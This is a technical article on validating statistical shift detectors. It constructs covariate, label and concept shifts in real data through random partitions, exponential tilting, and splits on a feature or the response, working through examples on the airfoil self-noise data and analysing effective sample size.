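# Testing Shift Detectors with Constructed Data Shifts: Exponential Tilting and Splits on a Feature or the Response

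## What a shift detector compares, and what can change in data

A shift detector is a statistical procedure that compares reference data with new data to decide whether a stated property has changed. The reference data are usually those used to build a predictive model, and the new data are those the model is now applied to. A model that did well on the old data may do badly on data that differ from them, often without any visible sign of failure. For example, a hospital that fits a model to last year's patients and applies it to this year's assumes that the two groups are alike in the ways that affect the model's accuracy.

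To state what "alike" means, write X for the covariates, the input variables from which the model predicts (age, blood pressure, the pixels of an image). A single covariate is a feature. Write Y for the response, the quantity to predict, which goes by the name of label when it is a class such as "sick" or "well". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of covariates and response, and it factors in two ways:

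P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often. P(Y | X), read "Y given X", describes how the response depends on the inputs, which is what a predictive model is trained to estimate. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, classifies shifts by the factor that changes, as is common practice.

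### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same.

Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. The usual example comes from medical diagnosis, where a disease becomes more common but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.

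Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the name used in one region will give the wrong name in another.

Usage varies between fields. Researchers who study data streams, where observations arrive one after another, use the term "drift", and according to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) they typically count any change in P(X, Y) as concept drift. They call a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. Some authors also use "concept shift" only when P(X) stays the same. For testing detectors, it is more useful to define concept shift as any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) changes too.

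The categories overlap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well cough. Then 80 sick and 180 well patients cough, and a cough means a 31 percent chance of disease. If the disease spreads to 300 of the 1,000 patients and the cough rates in both groups stay the same, 240 sick and 140 well patients cough, and a cough means a 63 percent chance of disease. This is label shift by construction, but it also changes P(X), because more people cough, and P(Y | X). A model that learned the 31 percent figure is now wrong. Label shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged if the covariates completely determine the response, as they would if a symptom occurred in all of the sick and none of the well.

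### What detectors compare

The simplest detectors use only the inputs, so they need no responses for the new data. This is useful because responses often come late. For example, a bank learns only months after making a loan whether the borrower has defaulted. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five of these detectors that are common in industry, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one feature at a time; the Population Stability Index, which compares histograms; and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features jointly.

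A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs don't change. If everybody started calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the pictures would stay the same. In simulated streams, Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that an input-only detector picked up a covariate shift within 1,000 observations but missed every concept change. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that input-only detectors are also sensitive to benign shifts, in which the inputs change but the model predicts as well as before.

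Other detectors use inputs together with responses, so they can check for changes in P(Y | X) directly. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, devised a test of whether P(Y | X) is the same in two samples while allowing P(X) to differ. Oda's detector computes separate statistics for changes in P(X) and P(Y | X), so an alarm also shows which one changed. Both methods need the responses for new data to arrive soon. When Oda delayed the responses by 1,000 observations, the detector found real drift exactly 1,000 observations later.

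A large family of detectors tracks the model's errors and raises an alarm when they become more frequent. This also requires responses. Errors may become more frequent because the relation between inputs and response has changed, or because the inputs have moved into a region where the model was always inaccurate. In Oda's streams, the error-based detectors raised alarms when only P(X) had changed. A user who took such an alarm as a sign of concept shift would retrain the model unnecessarily. These detectors raise no alarm when a shift leaves the error rate unchanged, which is correct by their criterion.

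The remaining family uses the model's outputs, either its predictions or their uncertainty. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* describes a method that tracks an index of a classifier's uncertainty and is meant to catch problems before accuracy drops. For tabular data, Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrain the model's output stage to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while still fitting a small set of labeled reference cases. These two aims conflict on familiar data but interfere less on data far from the reference, so an unusually low loss on the reference cases triggers the alarm. The method needs no labels for the new batch. But a fixed model's outputs change only when its inputs do, so output-based detectors miss a pure concept shift for the same reason that input-based ones do.

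Some detectors combine the error rate with a comparison of distributions. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) puts these hybrids in a separate category.

### False alarms and power

Most detectors amount to hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that a particular distribution has not changed, and the detector rejects it when the data would be too surprising if it were true. Which distribution this is depends on the detector. An input-only test has the null hypothesis that P(X) is the same in both samples. Hu and Lei's test has the null hypothesis that P(Y | X) is the same, and allows P(X) to differ. The move from photographs to cartoons changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), so an alarm would be correct from the input-only test but false from Hu and Lei's.

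The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often a detector rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. The user normally chooses a target for it in advance, most often 5 percent. Power is how often the detector rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. The user cannot set power directly because it depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. Hu and Lei simulated a linear relation whose intercept rose by 0.5 and ran their test 1,000 times. In one configuration, it rejected in 48 percent of the runs with 200 new points and in 93 percent with 1,000. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of stability when the sample is small.

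A detector that raises fewer false alarms also tends to miss more real changes. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data about income, with no change in the data. The Population Stability Index at its usual threshold raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people a day, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. Maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every change when Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best on balance, detecting the largest shifts on up to 90 percent of days. With batches of 200, it raised false alarms on an average of 0.2 days in 30, fewer than the 1.5 days expected from a single test at the 5 percent level, so the set-up may make it look somewhat better than it is.

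### Density ratios from a classifier

Many of these methods rest on the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a point x is under the new distribution than under the reference distribution:

r(x) = p_new(x) / p_ref(x)

Estimating the two densities separately is hard when there are many covariates. A classifier offers a way round, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, set out as follows. Pool the covariates from both samples. Mark each reference point C = 0 and each new point C = 1. Then train any classifier that outputs probabilities, logistic regression for instance, to predict C from x. Bayes' rule gives

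P(C = 1 | x) / P(C = 0 | x) = [P(C = 1) / P(C = 0)] · r(x)

The left-hand side is the odds that a point at x belongs to the new sample, which the classifier estimates. The bracket is the ratio of the two sample sizes and is the same for every x, so the odds equal the density ratio up to a constant factor. With 1,000 reference points and 250 new ones, if the classifier gives even odds at some x, then r(x) = 1 / (250/1,000) = 4, so new data are four times as dense there as reference data. One can often ignore the constant, because a procedure that uses the ratios as weights divides them by their sum, which cancels it.

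If both samples come from the same distribution, the odds are the same everywhere and the classifier can do no better than guess. Such a classifier can therefore serve as a detector. Singh's version reports a shift when the classifier ranks a random new point above a random reference point at least 60 percent of the time; guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

The same method can test whether P(Y | X) has changed. Hu and Lei train one classifier on X alone and another on X and Y together. The first gives the density ratio for X, and the second gives the ratio of the joint densities. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the ratio of the conditional densities, which is constant if P(Y | X) has not changed.

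All this assumes overlap, meaning that both samples contain points in the same regions of covariate space. Where only new points occur, the ratio is infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues ran into this problem with random forests, which are classifiers that average many decision trees. The estimated probability of belonging to the new sample was exactly 1 in about 2 percent of cases, so they capped the estimates at 0.99. A poor classifier can also make a theoretically sound test unreliable. In a simulation where P(Y | X) had not changed, Hu and Lei found false alarm rates of about 6 percent with logistic regression, which had the right form for the data. With random forests, the rate was 14 percent for 200 new points and 83 percent for 5,000. The rate rose with more data because the test's precision improved faster than the accuracy of the estimated ratio.

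### Why testers construct shifts

In a simulation the tester knows whether P(Y | X) changed, but in deployment nobody does. A bank can't check whether its detector was right to raise an alarm, or right not to, because it has no record of whether or how the data changed. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that even the time of a change is typically unknown in real data. Some researchers instead retrain the model after each alarm and check whether its predictions improve, but that mixes up the quality of the detector with the model's capacity to adapt. A few real streams, including the INSECTS benchmark that Oda used, have documented change points, though the documentation gives only the time of each change, not which factor of the joint distribution changed.

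With wholly artificial data, the tester knows what shift is present, but the distributions tend to be much simpler than real ones. A constructed shift is a compromise in which the tester deliberately introduces a difference into real data. Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffle the observations, because a real stream may already contain unrecorded drift, and then inject a change at a point they choose. With a single table of data, a tester can resample the rows with weights that grow exponentially in some covariates (exponential tilting), or split the rows according to the value of a feature or the response.

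### The airfoil data

Tibshirani and colleagues built their shifts from the same dataset as Hu and Lei, 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of the noise a wing section makes. The data come from NASA, and the University of California, Irvine, distributes them as *Airfoil Self-Noise* (Brooks, Pope and Marcolini, 1989). The tests used wing sections of different sizes with one standard profile (NACA 0012) in an anechoic (echo-suppressing) tunnel. The span of the section and the position of the observer stayed the same throughout.

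The response is the scaled sound pressure level in decibels. The five covariates are the sound's frequency, the angle of attack (the tilt of the wing section against the air stream), the chord length (the distance from the wing section's front edge to its back edge), the air velocity, and the displacement thickness on the suction side (a measure of the layer of slowed air along the surface). Both papers use the logarithms of frequency and displacement thickness.

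The covariates take far fewer distinct values than there are rows. The dataset's page on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data, lists 1,456 distinct values of the response but only 105 of thickness, 27 of angle, 21 of frequency, six of chord length and four of velocity (OpenML, *airfoil_self_noise*, 2022). A tester can therefore split the rows by velocity at only three places, and by chord length at only five.

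## Deciding which verdict is correct for a constructed shift

A tester who constructs a shift knows how the two samples differ, but whether a detector should raise an alarm also depends on the detector's null hypothesis. A score that counted every alarm as a success would penalize a detector of changes in P(Y | X) for correctly raising no alarm when only P(X) had changed.

### Four null hypotheses

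The strictest null hypothesis is that P(X, Y) is the same in both samples. Any difference, even a harmless one, should then raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) cites earlier work of this kind by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who proposed retraining a model once its data stop looking like independent draws from one distribution.

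Input-only detectors have a narrower null hypothesis, that P(X) is unchanged.

For the third null, that P(Y | X) is unchanged, Hu and Lei require the two conditional distributions to agree at every x, except on a set of x with probability zero. They also assume that the same values of x can occur in both samples. If some x can occur in only one sample, the other sample's P(Y | X) is arbitrary at that x, so there is nothing to test there.

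The last null concerns a particular model f and allows its error to rise by a tolerance ε:

R_new(f) ≤ R_ref(f) + ε

R is the model's expected loss, for instance the share of cases it misclassifies. With a reference error of 20 percent and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an error of 24 percent satisfies the null and one of 26 percent violates it. A model that improves also satisfies the null. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue for this null because many shifts do no harm, and a needless alarm wastes time and money. For data that keep drifting, they use the average error since monitoring began, as do Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Using the average instead of the current error can reverse the verdict. After nine weeks at 20 percent and one week at 40 percent, the current error is far outside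 the tolerance, but the average, 22 percent, is within it.

P(X, Y) is unchanged exactly when P(X) and P(Y | X) are both unchanged, and the error is then unchanged too. No other verdict follows automatically. For example, a change in P(X) alone can raise the error, and a change in P(Y | X) can leave it the same.

### How selection changes P(Y | X)

Resampling and splitting are both forms of selection. The tester keeps each point with a weight s(x, y), which is a smooth function in a tilt and either 0 or 1 in a clean split. The new joint distribution is

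p_new(x, y) = s(x, y) · p(x, y) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write m(x) for the average weight at x, that is, the sum of s(x, y) · p(y | x) over all values of y (an integral if the response is continuous). Summing the joint distribution over y gives the new distribution of the inputs:

p_new(x) = p(x) · m(x) / Z

Dividing the joint distribution by this gives the new conditional distribution:

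p_new(y | x) = s(x, y) · p(y | x) / m(x)

P(Y | X) is therefore unchanged exactly when s(x, y) equals m(x) for every y that can occur at x, which means the weight does not depend on y once x is fixed. It may depend on x in any way, because a weight that depends only on x cancels. P(X) is unchanged exactly when m(x) is the same for every x. In a split, the reference group is also a selection, with weight 1 − s(x, y). If s depends only on x, so does 1 − s, and both groups keep the original P(Y | X).

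The same condition appears in the literature on selection bias, where researchers have a selected sample and want to learn about the population. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that one can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data alone, however large the sample, if and only if selection is independent of Y given X. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished selection that depends on nothing, on x only, on y only, and on both or a hidden variable. A random partition, a covariate tilt and a response split are examples of the first three.

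### A two-by-two example

In this example, 1,000 points have a binary covariate X and a binary response Y, with P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8. The table gives the weighted counts after tripling the weight of the points with X = 1 and, separately, of the points with Y = 1.

| | X=0, Y=0 | X=0, Y=1 | X=1, Y=0 | X=1, Y=1 | P(X=1) | P(Y=1) at X=0 | P(Y=1) at X=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
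| Original | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X=1 tripled | 400 | 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Y=1 tripled | 400 | 300 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Tripling the cases with X = 1 multiplies both Y counts in that group by three, so the odds of Y = 1 stay the same. Tripling the cases with Y = 1 triples those odds in both groups, from 0.25 to 0.75 at X = 0 and from 4 to 12 at X = 1. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of biased training data, proves that selection on a binary label always multiplies the odds of Y = 1 at every x by the same factor, the probability of keeping a case with Y = 1 divided by the probability of keeping one with Y = 0. The odds at X = 1 are therefore 16 times those at X = 0 both before and after the change. Bareinboim and colleagues note that selection on the outcome leaves this odds ratio unchanged, so a detector that compared only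 odds ratios would miss the shift.

Tripling the weight of Y = 1 also raises P(X = 1) from 0.50 to 0.65, because most points with Y = 1 have X = 1. An input-only detector should raise an alarm, and the alarm is correct because the detector's null hypothesis is that P(X) has not changed. But the alarm is not evidence that the detector can recognize a change in P(Y | X), because multiplying the weight of X = 1 by 1.86 would also raise P(X = 1) to 0.65 without changing P(Y | X).

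Selection can also change P(Y | X) without changing P(X). If the points at X = 0 get a weight of 0.75 when Y = 0 and 2 when Y = 1, their counts become 300 and 200. These still add up to 500, but P(Y = 1 | X = 0) doubles to 0.4. An input-only detector should report no shift.

A model that predicts Y = X makes 200 errors on the original 1,000 points and 400 on the 2,000 points in each tripled version. Its error rate is 20 percent on all three datasets, so a detector that tracks errors should not raise an alarm for either shift, even though P(Y | X) changed in one of them.

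### The correct verdicts

In the next table, "alarm" means the null is false and the detector should reject it, given enough data. "Not settled" means the verdict depends on the dataset or the model and does not follow from the construction.

| Construction | Nothing changed | P(X) unchanged | P(Y given X) unchanged | Error within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random partition | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
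| Covariate tilt | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Not settled |
| Feature split, feature kept | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm, but testable only where the groups overlap | Not settled |
| Feature split, feature dropped | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Response split | Alarm | Alarm if X helps to predict the group | Alarm unless X determines the group | Not settled |
| Altered labels | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Not settled |

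Hu and Lei used all of these on the airfoil data except altered labels and the feature split with the feature kept. They describe the random partition and the tilt as "clearly under the null", where their null is that P(Y | X) is unchanged. For the response split, they say that rejection is correct by construction.

When the data are split on a feature that stays in X, the weight depends only on x, so P(Y | X) cannot change. But after a clean split no x occurs in both groups, so the null hypothesis that P(Y | X) is the same in both is vacuous. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures how much better a classifier can tell two datasets apart when it sees Y as well as X. The result is zero under any pure covariate shift and can never exceed ln 2 − I, where I measures how well X alone separates the datasets and has a maximum of ln 2. If X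 separates them perfectly, the result is zero even if P(Y | X) changed. Oda therefore treats a low value as inconclusive when I is large. A tester should likewise treat the absence of an alarm as inconclusive when the detector could not have raised one. Moving a few randomly chosen points between the groups restores some overlap without making the weight depend on y.

**Feature split, feature dropped.** In the two-by-two example, tripling the weight of X = 1 raises the overall P(Y = 1) from 0.50 to 0.65. A detector given X can attribute this rise to the inputs. If the tester deletes X, no covariates remain, so the rise counts as a change in the distribution of the response given the covariates. In general, P(Y | X) for the remaining covariates is unchanged only if, among points that share those covariates, the response is unrelated to which group a point falls in. If the tester splits the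 airfoil data by velocity and then drops velocity, the correct verdict depends on whether this condition holds for the other four covariates. Whether P(X) for those four changes depends on how they are related to velocity. Hu and Lei dropped the feature in both of their feature splits, and they interpret the resulting p-values without a known answer to check them against.

The same problem arises outside constructed tests. Zadrozny advises including every variable that affects selection among the covariates, such as everything a doctor considers when choosing whom to treat. Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, list unobserved variables among the causes of a shift in P(Y | X). Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that selective labels can also look like a change in P(Y | X). For example, a lender learns about repayment only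 from the applicants it approved. Ulichney and Coston rule this out by assuming that selection depends only on recorded features.

**Response split.** The weight depends on y, so P(Y | X) changes wherever both groups of responses can occur at the same x. As with label shift in general, P(Y | X) stays the same only if the covariates fully determine the group. If the covariates give no information about the group, P(X) stays the same. Real datasets usually lie between these extremes, so both detectors should raise an alarm.

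**Altered labels.** The tester makes a random partition, then changes some labels in one part. This leaves P(X) unchanged. The selection formula does not apply, because relabeling moves points from one value of y to another. In Covertype, a dataset on types of forest cover, Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region with 22 percent of the data. The input-only measures stayed at zero, while Oda's measure rose nine standard errors above zero. Checking the overall share of each label wouldn't necessarily reveal a change like this. Oda also gave each row a label drawn for some other row, which preserves P(X) and P(Y) but destroys the relation between them. The tester should still confirm that an alteration had an effect, because swapping two classes changes nothing at an x where they are equally likely.

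### Why the error column needs labeled data

Only the random partition guarantees by construction whether the error stays within tolerance. Under a covariate tilt, the correct verdict depends on the model and the tolerance. Suppose that P(Y = 1 | X = 1) had been 0.6 in the two-by-two example. The model that predicts Y = X would be wrong 20 percent of the time at X = 0 and 40 percent at X = 1, or 30 percent overall. Tripling the relative weight of X = 1 would raise the overall error to 35 percent without changing P(Y | X). A detector should then raise an alarm if its tolerance is 3 points, but not if it is 10.

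A label shift can either raise or lower a model's error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two overlapping classes and used the best possible model for data in which class 1 makes up a quarter of the cases. By their formula, the model's error on such data is 12.7 percent. It falls to 8.7 percent if class 1 shrinks to a tenth of the cases and rises to 26 percent if class 1 grows to three quarters.

How drastic a shift looks also doesn't determine how much error it causes. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a network trained on clean images. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

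The verdict also depends on the type of model. Zadrozny sampled training sets from census data so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people, then tested the models on unbiased data. As the training sets grew, the bias affected logistic regression less and less, but naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, got worse.

Inputs alone cannot replace the measurement. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the reference distribution and the new P(X) does not determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy, unless a further assumption determines the new P(Y | X). In the two-by-two example, two shifts both give P(X = 1) = 0.65, but a model that always predicts Y = 1 has an error of 41 percent if the tester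 reweighted X and 25 percent if the tester tripled Y = 1. No method could distinguish these cases even with unlimited inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same argument to methods that output a set of candidate labels. A rule that uses no new labels gives the same output under two shifts with identical inputs, even if only one shift is harmful.

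If P(Y | X) is unchanged and the reference data cover the new inputs, weighting each reference loss by the density ratio gives the error on the new data. Ulichney and Coston observe that in deployment, nobody can directly test whether P(Y | X) is unchanged without new labels. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that the guarantees of label-free monitors rest on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. Their method uses a second model to label most of the new data and corrects the result with a few true labels. For example, suppose the error is 12 percent according to the second model's labels. On a small checked sample, it is 13 percent according to those labels and 20 percent according to the true ones. Adding the 7-point difference to the original 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 19 percent.

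The correct verdict is easier to work out for a constructed shift, because the original dataset has a response for every row. The tester can use these responses to decide the verdict while withholding them from a detector that would not have them in practice. The reference error must come from rows that the model was not trained on. Otherwise, the new error will look worse simply because the model has seen the old rows.

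The measurement has its own margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a one-sided margin of about 9 percentage points with 200 labeled cases and 4 points with 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas reduced this margin to about 2.5 points in a simulation with 1,000 cases by using bounds that account for the variance. If a shift leaves the error close to the tolerance, the correct verdict may remain unknown, and it is better not to score detectors on that shift.

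### The random partition as a control

A random partition is the only construction in the table for which all four nulls are true. This holds even if the dataset mixes several sources, because each row is assigned to a group at random. Every alarm is therefore false, whatever the detector tests. Without such a control, a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score on a test set made up of response splits and altered labels.

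One random partition is not enough to check a detector's false alarm rate, since a detector with a 5 percent rate will sometimes raise an alarm. If the true rate is 5 percent, an estimate from 100 partitions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and an estimate from 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Hu and Lei repeated both the random partition and the tilt 1,000 times and counted the rejections. They could not do this for the splits on a feature or the response, because the data determine the groups except for a few randomly moved points.

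The control should go through the same steps as the shifted data. If the tester draws the tilted sample with replacement, some rows appear more than once, and a detector might react to the duplicates. Drawing the control with replacement too, with equal weights and the same sample sizes, shows whether it does. Oda also warns that when copies of the same input appear in both datasets, a classifier can memorize them.

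A detector that monitors a stream needs a stream of unchanged data as its control. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a standard confidence bound with a 10 percent error rate and recomputed it as unchanged data arrived. The error rate stayed within 10 percent when they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but with continual checking the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10 percent.

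For detectors of changes in P(Y | X), a covariate tilt is a second and harder control. The null is still true, but the detector has to correct for the difference in P(X). Hu and Lei's theory requires an accurate density ratio only when P(X) differs. In a random partition the true ratio is 1 everywhere, so it is easy to estimate. A detector can therefore do well on random partitions and still raise false alarms on tilted data.

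## Building a covariate shift by exponential tilting

Exponential tilting turns one dataset into two samples whose covariates differ by a known amount. The tester gives each row a weight that depends only on its covariates, then draws a new sample in which rows with large weights turn up more often. In the simplest version the weight is

w(x) = exp(b·x) = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d)

where the tester chooses the vector b. A positive coefficient favors rows with large values of that covariate, a negative one favors small values, and zero leaves the covariate out of the weight. The new distribution of the inputs is p(x) · exp(b·x) / Z, so the tester knows the density ratio up to the constant Z. For a yes-or-no covariate, a tilt multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^b. Tripling the weight of X = 1 in the two-by-two example was therefore a tilt with b = ln 3, about 1.1.

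Exponential tilting is much older than shift detection. It is usually credited to the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher, and financial mathematicians still call it the Esscher transform. In 1976 the statistician David Siegmund used it to simulate sequential tests more efficiently. To estimate the probability of a rare event, one samples from a tilted distribution under which the event is common, then reweights the results to undo the tilt. Someone testing a shift detector needs only the sampling step, because the goal is to obtain a tilted sample.

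### The procedure

The airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues can serve as a worked example.

1. Split the rows at random into a reference part and a pool. Tibshirani and colleagues put half of the rows in the pool. They used a quarter to fit a linear regression and the last quarter to set the width of its prediction intervals. The shifted sample comes only from the pool, so no row can appear on both sides of the comparison.
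2. Put the covariates on sensible scales, because b·x adds up quantities in different units. With frequency in hertz, a coefficient of −1 would make a row at 1,000 Hz e^250 times as heavy as one at 1,250 Hz, and the lowest frequency would take all the weight. Taking logarithms of frequency and displacement thickness avoids this. Standardizing each covariate, or rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, also works.
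3. Choose the direction b. Tibshirani and colleagues chose (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which favors low frequencies and large thicknesses. With natural logarithms, exp(−log frequency + log thickness) is just thickness divided by frequency, so a row at 500 Hz weighs ten times as much as a row at 5,000 Hz with the same thickness. They also plotted the noise level against both covariates. Its spread varies with them, which gave a reason to expect that the shift would matter for prediction intervals.
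4. Compute the weights. Subtracting the largest value of b·x from all the others first prevents numerical overflow, and it changes nothing because constant factors cancel.
5. Draw rows from the pool with probability proportional to weight. Tibshirani and colleagues drew a quarter as many points as the pool contained, with replacement.
6. Check the result. Plots of each covariate's density before and after the tilt show whether the shift has the intended size. They should include the covariates with a zero coefficient, because these move too if they are correlated with a tilted one.

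Tibshirani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the random split, 5,000 times, so their results do not depend on a single random draw.

Unlike a tilt on the response, a covariate tilt leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, as long as the detector's inputs include every covariate used in the weight.

### Effective sample size

A few heavy rows can dominate a tilted sample. The usual measure of how far this has gone is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give about the same precision:

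n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. Four rows with weights 1, 1, 1 and 7 have an n_eff of 10²/52, or about 1.9. In weighted resampling, 1/n_eff is the probability that two draws with replacement pick the same row. A sample of 200 draws contains 19,900 pairs, so with an n_eff of 100, about 199 of those pairs will be the same row drawn twice.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic, but they also tested it. They built prediction intervals for the tilted data by weighting the reference rows by the density ratio. Coverage (the share of new cases whose true response falls inside the interval) varied more across random splits than it did without a shift. They then used unshifted data and unweighted rows, but kept only n_eff of the reference rows. Coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explained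 nearly all of the extra variation.

Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity*, proved a large-sample version of this. They study organizations that want to set prediction intervals from their combined data without sharing it. In the limit, a weighted reference sample yields the same distribution of coverage as n_eff unweighted rows from the new distribution. For intervals with a 90 percent target, their formula implies a standard deviation in coverage of about 3 percentage points when n_eff is 100 and nearly 6 when it is 25. The proof assumes that the density ratio is known and lies between two fixed positive bounds. A linear tilt of covariates that run from 0 to 1 keeps the ratio within such bounds. With Gaussian covariates the ratio has no upper bound, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the formula is still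 a useful guide.

### How strong a tilt is: the Gaussian case

With Gaussian covariates one can work out the strength of a tilt by hand. Suppose that x follows N(0, S), a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S. Its density is proportional to exp(−x'S⁻¹x/2), where the prime marks a transpose. Multiplying by exp(b·x) adds b'x to the exponent, and completing the square gives

−x'S⁻¹x/2 + b'x = −(x − Sb)'S⁻¹(x − Sb)/2 + b'Sb/2

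The last term is a constant, and the rest is the exponent of a Gaussian with mean Sb and covariance S. The tilt therefore moves the mean from 0 to Sb and leaves the variances and correlations unchanged. If two standardized covariates have a correlation of 0.5, tilting only the first with b = (1, 0) moves the means to (1, 0.5).

The number b'Sb, which is the variance of b·x in the original data, sums up the strength of the tilt. The mean of b·x moves by √(b'Sb) of its own standard deviations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log density ratio under the new distribution, is b'Sb/2. For the effective sample size, the average weight is exp(b'Sb/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2b'Sb), so the effective share of the rows is

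exp(b'Sb) / exp(2b'Sb) = exp(−b'Sb)

The last column of the table gives the chance that the best possible classifier ranks a random new point above a random reference point.

| Shift in standard deviations | b'Sb | Divergence | Effective share | Best classifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 78% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 11% | 86% |
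| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2% | 92% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.01% | 98% |

A shift of two standard deviations reduces 1,000 rows to an effective sample size (n_eff) of 18, even though it does not look extreme on a plot. At three standard deviations, the Gaussian formula gives an n_eff of 0.1. An actual sample can't have an n_eff below 1, so a value this low means that one or a few rows carry nearly all of the weight.

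Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) ran into this problem in *TILT*. The title refers to their method for training models under covariate shift, not to a way of constructing one, but one of their tests uses a Gaussian shift of this kind. In 4,096 dimensions, they moved the mean of the training inputs away from that of the target inputs in steps, up to a distance of 3 (b'Sb = 9). Weighting the 1,024 labeled training points by the density ratio worked as well as the other methods when there was no shift, but it deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew. The weights were exact, so estimation error can't explain the result.

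### Drawing with replacement or by rejection

Drawing with replacement gives a sample of any size, but it only approximates the tilted distribution, because every draw is a copy of some row in the pool. For example, tilting a standard Gaussian by b = 2 gives a Gaussian with mean 2, and about 11 percent of it lies above 3.2. The largest value in a pool of 1,000 values from the standard Gaussian is typically about 3.2, so the resampled data will contain almost nothing above that. The largest value will also have roughly a tenth of the total weight, so it will appear about 20 times in 200 draws.

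Drawing more points does not solve this. For estimating an average, m draws from a pool with effective size n_eff are about as informative as 1/(1/m + 1/n_eff) independent points. If n_eff is 100, then 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 91 independent points, and no number of draws is equivalent to more than 100. A detector that treats the 1,000 draws as independent will overstate its evidence.

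Duplicates also cause leaks between fitting and evaluation. If a tester draws the shifted sample first and then splits it into one part for training a classifier and another for measuring how well it separates new data from reference data, copies of the same row will land in both. A classifier that has memorized its training rows will then recognize the copies, so the shift looks easier to detect than it is. Splitting the pool first and resampling each part separately prevents this.

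Unless the tester divides the rows beforehand, a test point may be a copy of a training point, and this risk is greatest when the pool is small. Vejling and colleagues simulated 11 organizations, each with 50 training points and 100 calibration points drawn with replacement. That makes 1,650 points, but the airfoil data have only 1,503 rows, so some rows must occur more than once.

A milder form of the problem arises even without duplicates. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the density ratio from the same shifted points on which they then measured coverage. The estimate used only the inputs, so no responses leaked, but the weights still fit those points better than they would fit new ones. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) instead split the shifted data in two, using one part, with 300 points, to learn the weights and the other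 for testing.

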